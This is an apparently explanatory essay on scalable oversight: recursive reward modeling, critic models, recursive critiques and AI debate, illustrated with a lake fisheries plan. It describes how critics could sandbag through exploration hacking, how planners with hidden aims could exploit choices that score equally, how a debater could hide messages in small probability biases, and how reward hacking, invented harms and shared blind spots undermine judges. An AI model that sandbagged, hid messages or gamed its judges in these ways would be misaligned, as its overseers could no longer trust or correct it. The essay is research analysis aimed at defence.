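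The agency could give this job to the forecasting assistant in the last row, but that assistant would need feedback on its forecasts. If ecologists rate them, the assistant learns to write forecasts that ecologists find convincing, and the critic and the planning agent inherit the ecologists' mistakes. Dividing the forecast among several smaller assistants doesn't solve this, because one of them still has to predict what happens in year twelve. At some level of the recursion, a person must already know how such lakes turn out, or be able to find out before training ends. Records of past fish releases could supply part of that knowledge, but not for a fish that nobody has released before.

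### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of the method on novels. The training novels averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into short passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them. The same model then summarised groups of summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, human labelers compared alternative summaries by checking them against the text being summarised, so they could give feedback without reading the book. Each comparison would have cost more than 50 times as much if the labelers had read the whole book.

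For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020 and paid two labelers to read each one. The labelers rated the best model's summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below the average for human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than those at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. More training at the higher levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on every level.

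Some of the errors came from dividing up the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. A mystery novel poses a harder problem, because a clue may look trivial until the last chapter. If the summary of chapter two leaves the clue out, the higher-level summaries built from it cannot recover the clue. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes, such as a slowly growing resentment between two characters, that build up through hints that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

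The lake plan's harm could be missed in the same way. An assistant that summarised monitoring reports year by year might leave the slow decline of the tiny animals out of every summary. Wu and colleagues could detect such omissions because some labelers had read the whole book.

### Critics trained on planted flaws

OpenAI researchers next trained AI assistants to find faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in short summaries. Labelers who also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model listed about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were serious.

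A longer list of criticisms might include false ones that the labeler accepted. The researchers therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% of the time with it, so even with help they missed more than half. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help did not noticeably lower the quality of the criticisms.

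The models also failed to put some of what they had learned into words. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between several answers from the same model. In one, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a criticism, and a person judged whether it was valid and how serious it was. Choosing by the estimates gave better answers than choosing by the criticisms, and this gap did not shrink consistently in larger models. DeepMind's later critic similarly learned to recognise wrong solutions but struggled to lead the judge to the right verdict. An assistant that gives a lake plan a low score but can't explain why is of limited use to the person evaluating the plan.

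In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, inserted subtle bugs and described each one. To make the bugs hard to find, they checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

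CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. However, CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. People working with it wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

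In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second contractors gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and reading a confident criticism may itself lower a reviewer's opinion. Still, the results suggest that first reviewers were approving many flawed answers.

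When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on code without planted bugs, the critics did much worse, probably because contractors who did not know where the bugs were disagreed about which critique was better. A trainer could plant an arithmetic mistake in a fisheries plan in the same way. But to plant a harm that appears in year fifteen, the trainer would already have to know of a change to the plan that causes it.

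McAleese and colleagues call critiques "only the first step of recursive reward modeling" and say they do not know when adding another level would be worthwhile. They also did not train a model on the improved reviews, so they assumed rather than showed that catching more bugs would lead to better code. An assistant that made the same mistake in every review could worsen training.

### Critiques of critiques

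More recently, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) added further levels in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, testing whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice exam questions. Other participants wrote critiques by reading two of the answers and giving their own verdict, with reasons. At the third level, a participant also read two of these critiques, and at the fourth, a participant also read two critiques of critiques.

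Accuracy rose at every level. In mathematics it went from 66.3% for the original answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and finally 93.8%. On an English reading test it went from 49.1% to 67.2%. Each final verdict drew on six earlier pieces of work, so a fair comparison is a majority vote among seven people who answer independently. Such votes were right 85.9% of the time in mathematics and 57.0% in English, so reading other people's reasoning added 8 to 10 points. Each test had only 64 questions, so the last rise in mathematics, from 90.6% to 93.8%, amounts to two questions.

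The researchers then replaced everyone except the final judge with an AI model. They used harder questions, on which the models did better than the participants.

| Test | Model | Person alone | With AI answers | With AI critiques too | With AI critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
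| English | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English | Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who saw two AI answers were between 1.6 and 7.0 points more accurate than the answers were, so they could improve on a system that outperformed them when they worked alone. Most of the gain came from seeing the answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy in three of the four rows, but then adding critiques of those critiques lowered it in three.

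Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. This makes the results look better than they would be in practice, because on a question the model always gets wrong, every answer the person sees is wrong.

A further experiment used AI models at every level. On difficult questions where both answers were wrong, a critic based on Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer 13.6% of the time, and one based on Qwen2.5 14B did so 1.1% of the time. Higher levels did no better, and at the last level each model corrected fewer than 3% of such cases. These were small models with no special training as critics, and the critics trained in later debate experiments were much better at spotting wrong solutions. Still, the result fits the worry about accumulating errors. Extra levels can help when assistants disagree, but they rarely helped these models when the assistants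 were both wrong.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

All these tests used material that someone could mark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined the choice between proposals for AI safety research, which nobody can mark quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

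The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so in 77%. The remaining models scored between about 41% and the high fifties, and none was clearly better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

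Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. In the discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

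We may learn more from the researchers' disagreements than from the models' scores. Before the discussions, two researchers comparing proposals written for the same question agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when the researcher was strongly confident, and the 77% applies only to pairs with a large difference in score. So there was hardly any expert consensus for a model to learn on an ordinary pair of proposals.

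Leike and colleagues' assumption is about evaluating outcomes, so this does not refute it. A judge of a proposal has to predict the results that a reviewer of a finished paper can look at. But the lake plan is also a proposal, and the agency has to choose before there is an outcome to evaluate.

*TASTE* also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research would succeed. *TastyBench* instead tests whether models can predict, before anyone carries out a research idea, if it will lead to useful results. It ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, which gives researchers a later outcome to check the predictions against. But citations are a proxy too, because a paper that is fashionable but mistaken can gather them as quickly as one that reports a lasting discovery.

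Models are also weaker than people at producing research ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached 18% of the human level at matching the published ideas. This figure and the 60% from *TASTE* are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show whether judging is easier than producing. Testing that directly would require having the same people or models both write and judge proposals, then waiting to see which research succeeded.

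## Whether an opponent will raise a harm no one was trained to seek

Assistants in recursive reward modeling check what someone has told them to check, so one that counts the tiny animals in water samples will probably not warn anyone about a parasite in the hatchery. Debate offers a way around this. A critic gains whenever the judge rules against its opponent, so it has a reason to find any harm that would change the judge's mind, even one the developer didn't think of. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* argues more generally that competing models have a reason to discover and explain flaws that a judge would miss for lack of expertise, care or time.

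A fixed list of harms gives a critic no reason to look for harms outside the list. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that as researchers patch known loopholes in a reward, further training moves on to unpatched ones. A critic might search just as widely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives examples of search and learning methods that reached solutions their designers had not anticipated, including Go strategies that went against centuries of human intuition. The same ability that lets planning systems exploit gaps in a reward could help critics find harms. The best evidence for this comes from mathematics, where Kenton and colleagues found that training with a critic reduced reward hacking, but their judge could check a disputed step on the spot.

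### From foreseeing a harm to punishing it

An unlisted harm affects the reward only if four conditions hold:

- The critic can foresee it.
- The critic looks for it.
- The critic gains by raising it.
- The judge accepts it.

Suppose a critic has a 0.6 chance of foreseeing that the lake plan will lead to algae, counting both the ability and the effort to look. If it foresees the algae, it has a 0.8 chance of raising them, and if it raises them, the judge has a 0.7 chance of accepting the warning. The chance that the harm counts is

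0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336,

or about one in three. Perfecting a single step doesn't help much. A critic that always raised what it foresaw would increase the chance only to 0.42.

One in three may still be enough for training if the failures vary from debate to debate. Suppose the altered-fish plan would beat restocking in 60% of debates if nobody mentioned algae, and always loses when the algae count against it. It then wins only about 40% of the time, and training shifts towards restocking. But the 0.6 could also mean that critics always foresee six kinds of harm out of ten and never foresee the other four. Then no number of debates will discourage those four. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for judges in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* and worry only about systematic errors.

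### Shared blind spots

Developers often train two copies of one model against each other, so both may overlook the same harm. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested AI models on checking answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each model's errors.

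Using a different model as the critic may help less than one would hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%, but some wrong options are more tempting than others, so some agreement above 33% is to be expected. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

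Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of answers, and independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.5. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, so a planner, a critic and a judge could all miss the same harm even if they came from three companies. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps when the critic knows better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. A reader of their study raised a similar worry about critics and judges from one model family.

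Forecasts are closer to the lake problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between people. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves a fraction

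(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variance of a single forecaster's error. For three forecasters this is about 85% when r is 0.77 and 47% when r is 0.2, so asking three models gains little.

The 0.77 probably overstates the shared blind spots, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem. Its 15 small models estimated numerical quantities, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, but quantities of extreme size inflate this figure. Methods that give less weight to extreme cases put it at 0.64 to 0.67. When the researchers also removed the tendency of errors to change with the size of the answer, the range was 0.60 to 0.69, so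 the models shared errors that this tendency does not explain. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different ones.

Debate needs only one debater to notice the problem, however, and models rarely all fail together. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to only 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 mathematics questions. The researchers set aside two of the six and traced the rest to conventions or rules of thumb that all four models had learned. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A debate would let a lone dissenter explain its answer. But fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer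 about 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% doesn't show that some model usually knew the law.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

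A second model therefore seems worth having, mainly to catch oversights peculiar to one model. It protects much less against assumptions common in the literature. If the ecology papers that every model learned from assume that the tiny animals always recover, critics from four companies may all leave the animals out.

### What the judge teaches the critic

A critic may foresee a harm and still not raise it. Suppose it has room for one objection, and that pointing out a mistake in the plan's budget wins 40% of debates while warning about algae wins 10%, because the judge discounts harms that far in the future. Reinforcement learning will make the budget objection more common until the critic hardly ever mentions algae, even though the algae matter far more.

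The developer may then take the critic's silence as evidence that the plans are safe. A more receptive judge may not help quickly, because training can't reward warnings the critic no longer gives.

It is also unclear how much the reward for winning makes critics search. Jacob Pfau investigated why stronger critiques had barely helped in Arcadia Alignment's tests, and found that most of the benefit of adding a critic came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems when the other side could reply. In these tests, critics helped mainly by saying what they would have said anyway. That may be enough to catch common programming errors, but probably not a harm that takes a deliberate search to find.

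### Critics that hold back on purpose

A debater might also stay silent to keep training from changing its behaviour. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training will not reinforce them. For example, it might leave out good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them.

This can work because reinforcement learning only strengthens arguments that the critic sometimes makes. If the critic mentions algae in one debate in a thousand, 100,000 debates will contain about 100 mentions, and if these win, training will make them more common. At one in a million, there is about a 90% chance that the same 100,000 debates contain no mention. In a zero-sum game, debaters should find it hard to stay silent about a harm, since whichever one raises it first gains. But the silence could last if both are copies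 of a model with the same unwanted goal.

An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the debaters are not giving up large rewards in this way. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for obtaining one:

- Train another model to predict how much reward untried strategies would bring.
- Take the best of many samples from a trusted model, to estimate how much exploration the debaters should at least be capable of.
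- Use the network's internal workings to judge whether training levelled off because the debaters had reached their best play or because they had failed to explore.
- Analyse the weights for signs that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on the reward.
- Study models built to hold back, in order to argue that this model is unlikely to do so.
- Freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.

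They write that they do not currently know how to get robust guarantees and expect to need new techniques for looking inside networks. Some ideas have clear limits. A trusted model weaker than the debaters may never think of the argument they are hiding, and an opponent that shares the unwanted goal may keep holding back however long it is trained.

Even a perfect guarantee would cover only arguments that win. If the judge dismisses remote harms, a critic loses no reward by never mentioning algae, so it passes the test. Buhl and colleagues similarly note that more exploration won't necessarily improve outcomes if the reward is bad.

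Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* recommends aggressively training critics to point out flaws that people have planted or already know about. This could teach critics to report flaws in general, but a critic that can tell familiar flaws from new ones could report only the familiar ones. Silence is harder to correct through training when the judge is weak. In small models, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that critics silent on one topic relearned to object more slowly when the judge penalised their silence less reliably.

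### Choices that make no difference to the judge

A fisheries plan leaves many details open, such as the hatchery, the strain of altered fish and the month of release. If ten details each have two options that the judge rates equally, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the plan tie for the top score. A planner with a hidden aim can pick whichever version serves that aim without losing any reward. The harm may not be visible in a single plan. For example, a strain of fish might be safe in each of a hundred lakes considered separately, but if all the lakes use it, one disease could empty them all.

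Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debates about whether individual claims are true might miss errors that are harmless on their own and harmful together. The UK AI Security Institute's proposed answer is unexploitable search, part of the series on debate introduced by Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*. It aims to make a system vary its choices among equally good answers, so that a hidden aim cannot steer them. The proposal uses a game:

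1. Bob secretly chooses a test that some answers fail, such as "does not use the same strain as the neighbouring lakes".
2. Alice gives an answer without knowing the test.
3. If her answer passes, she wins. If it fails, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good answer that passes.

Alice loses if she is predictable, because Bob can choose a test that her usual answer fails. If she has unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose at random among all the top-scoring answers. If every harmful answer has a harmless counterpart with the same score, this strategy gives a harmless answer at least half the time. The researchers do not know how well the game works with realistic debaters.

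Half would be poor protection for a lake that cannot recover from a single failure. Randomness also doesn't protect against a harm that all the top-scoring plans share. If every strain of the altered fish eats too many of the tiny animals, choosing a strain at random still ruins the lake. Unexploitable search guards against a planner that knows which option is harmful, but not against a harm nobody has foreseen.

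### Looking for what the evaluation leaves out

Leike and colleagues write that in recursive reward modeling, the breakdown of an evaluation into parts for the assistants "needs to be exhaustive". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to take this requirement seriously. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that leaving something out of the reward, such as rewarding the catch and ignoring algae, usually does not produce an unhackable proxy. If the system can follow any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant. A real training run reaches only some of these policies, so an incomplete breakdown makes harm possible but not certain.

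To address this, Leike and colleagues would have one agent propose the breakdown and another suggest what it omits. For the lake, one might list catch, cost and water quality, and the other might add parasites. The second agent can earn a reward for pointing out a real omission even when the plan turns out to be sound. But the agents may be copies of one model, and if both overlook a harm, neither will be penalised for the omission. The person also still has to recognise that an omission matters.

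A developer could estimate how many harms are missing the way ecologists estimate fish populations, by netting twice and counting how many fish are caught both times. Suppose one assistant lists 20 harms, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the assistants have found 25, so about five are missing. This assumes that they search independently. If they think alike and 14 harms appear on both lists, the estimated total falls to about 21. They have also found 21, so the combined list looks complete even if both assistants missed many harms.

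Leike and colleagues also suggest judging a breakdown by its later real-world results. For the lake, this would mean waiting fifteen years to learn that the evaluation should have covered algae.

### Invented harms

Rewarding critics for raising unlisted harms also rewards them for inventing them. Critics in earlier experiments invented bugs and quotations, which a careful reader could check against the code or the text, but nobody can check a collapse predicted for year fifteen before the verdict. Asking a critic to look again may make the problem worse. Song cites his earlier work, in which a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62% without finding more real errors.

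If 100 of 1,000 plans would do serious late harm, then with the probabilities in the lake example, the judge rejects about 34 of those 100. If critics also persuade the judge of an invented harm in 20% of the 900 good plans, the judge rejects 180 good plans. A stricter judge might accept real warnings only 50% of the time instead of 70%, but reject only 5% of good plans because of invented harms. That judge would reject about 24 harmful plans and 45 good ones. The more lenient judge is better only if letting a harmful plan through is more than about 14 times as bad as losing a good one, which might be true for a fishery that could never recover.

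Invented harms also weaken the training signal. If critics can attack safe and dangerous plans equally well, a planner gains nothing by avoiding real dangers. It does better by proposing plans that are hard to invent harms for, perhaps because they change very little or leave out details.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that debaters might be allowed to block types of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. Claims about distant harms would be a natural candidate, but blocking them would remove the true warning about algae along with the invented ones.

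## Checking a predicted future step by step

A judge who can't check a claim about year fifteen all at once might still check it in pieces. Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that this works if the future follows from the present by a fixed rule that everyone knows. Their argument uses the same halving as the debate about counting primes, and it is the main formal reason to think that debate could work for judging distant outcomes.

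### Halving fifteen years

Suppose a computer model describes the lake with a short list of numbers, such as the amounts of fish, tiny animals and algae. A rule with no randomness computes each list from the one before it. The model covers fifteen years in 1,024 steps of a little over five days each. Alice says the model ends with a healthy lake, and Bob says it doesn't.

1. Alice states the lake's condition after 1,024 steps and after 512.
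2. If her ending is wrong, the rule cannot lead both from the start to her midpoint and from her midpoint to her ending. Bob says which half is false.
3. Alice states the midpoint of that half, and Bob again says which part is false.
4. They continue until a single step remains. The judge applies the rule once and sees whether Alice followed it.

If Alice broke the rule only at step 700, the debate takes ten halvings:

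| Halving | Steps in dispute | Alice's midpoint | Half that Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,024 | 512 | 512–1,024 |
| 2 | 512–1,024 | 768 | 512–768 |
| 3 | 512–768 | 640 | 640–768 |
| 4 | 640–768 | 704 | 640–704 |
| 5 | 640–704 | 672 | 672–704 |
| 6 | 672–704 | 688 | 688–704 |
| 7 | 688–704 | 696 | 696–704 |
| 8 | 696–704 | 700 | 696–700 |
| 9 | 696–700 | 698 | 698–700 |
| 10 | 698–700 | 699 | 699–700 |

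Step 700 falls in the eleventh year. Suppose the rule makes algae grow by 2% whenever the tiny animals are scarce. Alice predicts 50 tonnes of algae and few animals after step 699, but only 49 tonnes of algae after step 700. The judge calculates that there should be 51 tonnes, so Bob wins.

Doubling the number of steps adds only one halving. A model that advanced one second at a time would take about 473 million steps to cover fifteen years, and the debate would need 29 halvings.

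Bob has to find the false half himself. He could not feasibly do this with an obfuscated argument, but here he can run the model. He runs 512 steps to test the first half, then 256, and so on, for a total of 1,023. An honest debater therefore does about as much work as running the model once.

### A future made of plausible accidents

Irving and colleagues explain that the halving method fails when chance affects the outcome, as weather does in a real lake. A dishonest debater can choose the random events so that each step is plausible even though the future as a whole is implausible.

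Suppose each quarter has a 50% chance of a cold spell that kills many young fish, independently of the other quarters. Alice wants the judge to reject the harmless restocking plan, so she describes forty cold quarters in a row, after which the fishery collapses. The probability of such a run is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But Bob can't point to a false step, because each cold quarter is plausible on its own.

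Bob also can't win just by calculating that probability, because every exact sequence of forty cold and mild quarters is equally unlikely, including an honest one. The total number of cold quarters shows that Alice is being dishonest, since about 99% of sequences have between 12 and 28.

Irving and colleagues suggest that an honest debater could sometimes expose a misleading future in this way, by finding a quantity in which random ups and downs don't cancel out. They doubt that such a quantity always exists. Alice could also hide her luck better. The fish spawn in spring, so she could make all ten springs cold, along with ten of the other thirty quarters, for an ordinary total of twenty cold quarters. Bob would have to think of counting the springs separately. And if he tried enough patterns, he would find something odd in an honest future too.

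Bob could also describe a second, equally plausible future in which the lake thrives. This shows the judge that a single future can't settle the question. However, a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a typical future.

The debaters could also fix all the random numbers in advance and make them part of the question. The model then has only one possible future, so halving works again, which is why chance does not contradict the PSPACE theorem. But the debaters would have to learn what follows from one particular list of random numbers. Irving and colleagues think realistic AI systems probably could not learn this, especially in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly.

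One list of random numbers also gives only one future. To establish the chance of collapse, Alice could state how many of about a million lists lead to collapse, and the debaters could repeatedly halve the set of lists, as they did with the range of primes. Twenty halvings would isolate one list, and ten more would isolate one step. But the debaters might have to run about a billion steps to know the right count for each half. Irving and colleagues left open whether there is a natural way to debate a process that involves chance.

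### Taking chance out of the debaters' hands

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed doubly-efficient debate, which solves part of this problem. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than the debaters. The theory also allows for random human judgments, since different people may answer the same question differently.

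The debaters follow an agreed procedure, which can be a plan in ordinary language. The basic version works like this:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is "yes", given the results so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If what remains is no larger than Alice's probability, the result is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
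4. Bob can stop the debate at any step by objecting to Alice's probability. The judge then collects many independent answers to that one question, and Alice loses if the share of "yes" answers is too far from her figure.
5. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

Suppose Alice gives a cold quarter a probability of 0.5. She supplies 0.83 and Bob supplies 0.41. The sum is 1.24, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.24, which is below 0.5, so the quarter is cold. As long as Bob picks his number at random, the result is random whatever Alice picks. She can get forty cold quarters in a row only through extraordinary luck or by overstating their probability, and Bob can object to an overstated probability.

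Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate the method with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and says that a person would find it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters check only that study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them find it flawed.

### The main theorem

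Small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up over a long procedure, so the theorem limits how sensitive the procedure can be. Let J stand for the true probabilities of each answer and J′ for any other set of probabilities. The procedure has sensitivity K if

|P(yes under J) − P(yes under J′)| < K × (largest difference between J and J′).

With K = 5, for example, changing every probability by at most one percentage point changes the chance of a final "yes" by less than five percentage points.

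The theorem covers procedures that end in "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. For a procedure of T steps with questions of length l, there is a debate in which:

- **Honesty has the advantage.** If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If it is no, an honest Bob limits her chance to 2/5, whatever she does.
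- **The honest debater's work is limited.** It takes time O(K² T log T), meaning at most a constant multiple of K² T log T.
- **The judge's work is smaller.** The judge needs O(K²) human answers and O(K² + l log T) time.

Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between 3/5 and 2/5. The majority of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves the correctness result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but leaves out some of the limits on computing time and memory.

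The number of human answers does not depend on T, so a billion-step forecast needs no more than a thousand-step forecast with the same K. But the number can still be very large. With K = 1 and the paper's constants, the judge collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A better analysis could probably reduce this a lot, though the bound would still quadruple whenever K doubled.

The debate saves the judge effort only if K is well below the square root of T. Forecasts of irreversible harm may often fail this condition. Suppose a lake has a 99% chance of surviving each quarter and can never recover from a collapse. Its chance of surviving all sixty quarters is about 55%, but it would be about 30% if the quarterly chance were 98%. A change of one point at each step moves the result by about 25 points, so K is around 25 or more, while the square root of 60 is less than 8. The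 forecast would be less sensitive for a lake that recovers quickly from a bad quarter, because early errors would fade.

The result also depends on the question asked. If the procedure simulates one future and reports whether the lake is healthy, a lake with a 10% chance of collapse counts as a clear "yes". An agency that cares about that risk would need a procedure that simulates many futures and counts the collapses.

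### Small biases that the judge tolerates

The judge has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities, because honest debaters can only estimate them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use this tolerance for another purpose without changing the verdict. In the paper's example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

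With K = 1, the debater can shift each probability by up to about 0.04 percentage points without noticeably affecting its chance of winning. The information it can convey this way grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, so with shifts this small it would need millions of steps to convey much. The problem is minor for a short forecast but could matter if people read a long simulated future for more than its verdict.

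Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object when Alice's errors tend in one direction over many steps. Averaging over 100 steps makes the check ten times as sensitive but gives the judge more work. Their proof covers only constant shifts of this kind, not every way of hiding a message in a debate.

### The starting state and the law of change

A simulation needs a starting state and a rule for how that state changes, and neither halving debate nor doubly-efficient debate supplies them. In the halving debate, the judge checks that Alice applied the agreed rule. If that rule describes the lake incorrectly, she can apply it perfectly and win with a wrong prediction for year fifteen.

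Halving also works badly on disagreements about the rule itself. Suppose one rule keeps the number of tiny animals constant and another reduces it by 0.1% at each step. After 1,024 steps, the second rule leaves only about 36% of them. But when the debaters narrow the dispute to one step, the judge has to assess a 0.1% difference, which is far too small for a net survey to detect. The debaters could argue separately about which rule is right, but they would need evidence from real lakes, which they can't get by dividing the simulation more finely.

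Errors in the starting state can have equally large effects. If an error doubles every year, it grows more than 32,000-fold in fifteen years. A survey wrong by one part in 10,000 would then lead to a forecast wrong by more than 300%. Alice and Bob might both accept the survey, and then the debate would never reach the mistake.

Doubly-efficient debate allows the judge to consult sources other than people, including sensors, but observing the lake could settle a dispute about year twelve only in theory. The judge would need many independent observations of the lake under the same conditions, and only one will ever be available, twelve years too late. In practice, the answers would have to come from people's opinions or from another model. The debate would then establish what people think of the step, and they may all be wrong in the same way.

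Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed this kind of bias in human judgments as a subject for future work. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that debate theory assumes people would reach a safe answer if they could carry out the whole procedure. If ecologists would approve every step of a fifteen-year forecast and it would still be wrong, debate only reaches the same wrong forecast with less human effort.

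The post suggests letting Bob overrule the human answers on a small share of questions, so that Alice wins only if her argument survives that many errors. It is hard to choose which questions to measure that share against. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate into that 1%. Questions about the twelfth year of a lake with a new kind of fish are already far from what people normally judge. A reader also asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions that have no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time could answer some of them better, which would help only where more effort brings people closer to the truth.

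Lechner and colleagues suggest that the theory may focus on the wrong advantage. It mostly assumes that AI systems can compute more than people can, but they think the main advantage will probably be facts about the world that people have not learned. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They think it probably succeeds because it has learned which shapes occur in nature, rather than because it can solve every case of a hard mathematical problem. An AI system might similarly forecast a lake's future from patterns in thousands of earlier cases. It might then have no step-by-step simulation to show the judge, who would instead have to ask how well those patterns had predicted other lakes.

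## Forecasts and counterfactuals the judge cannot check

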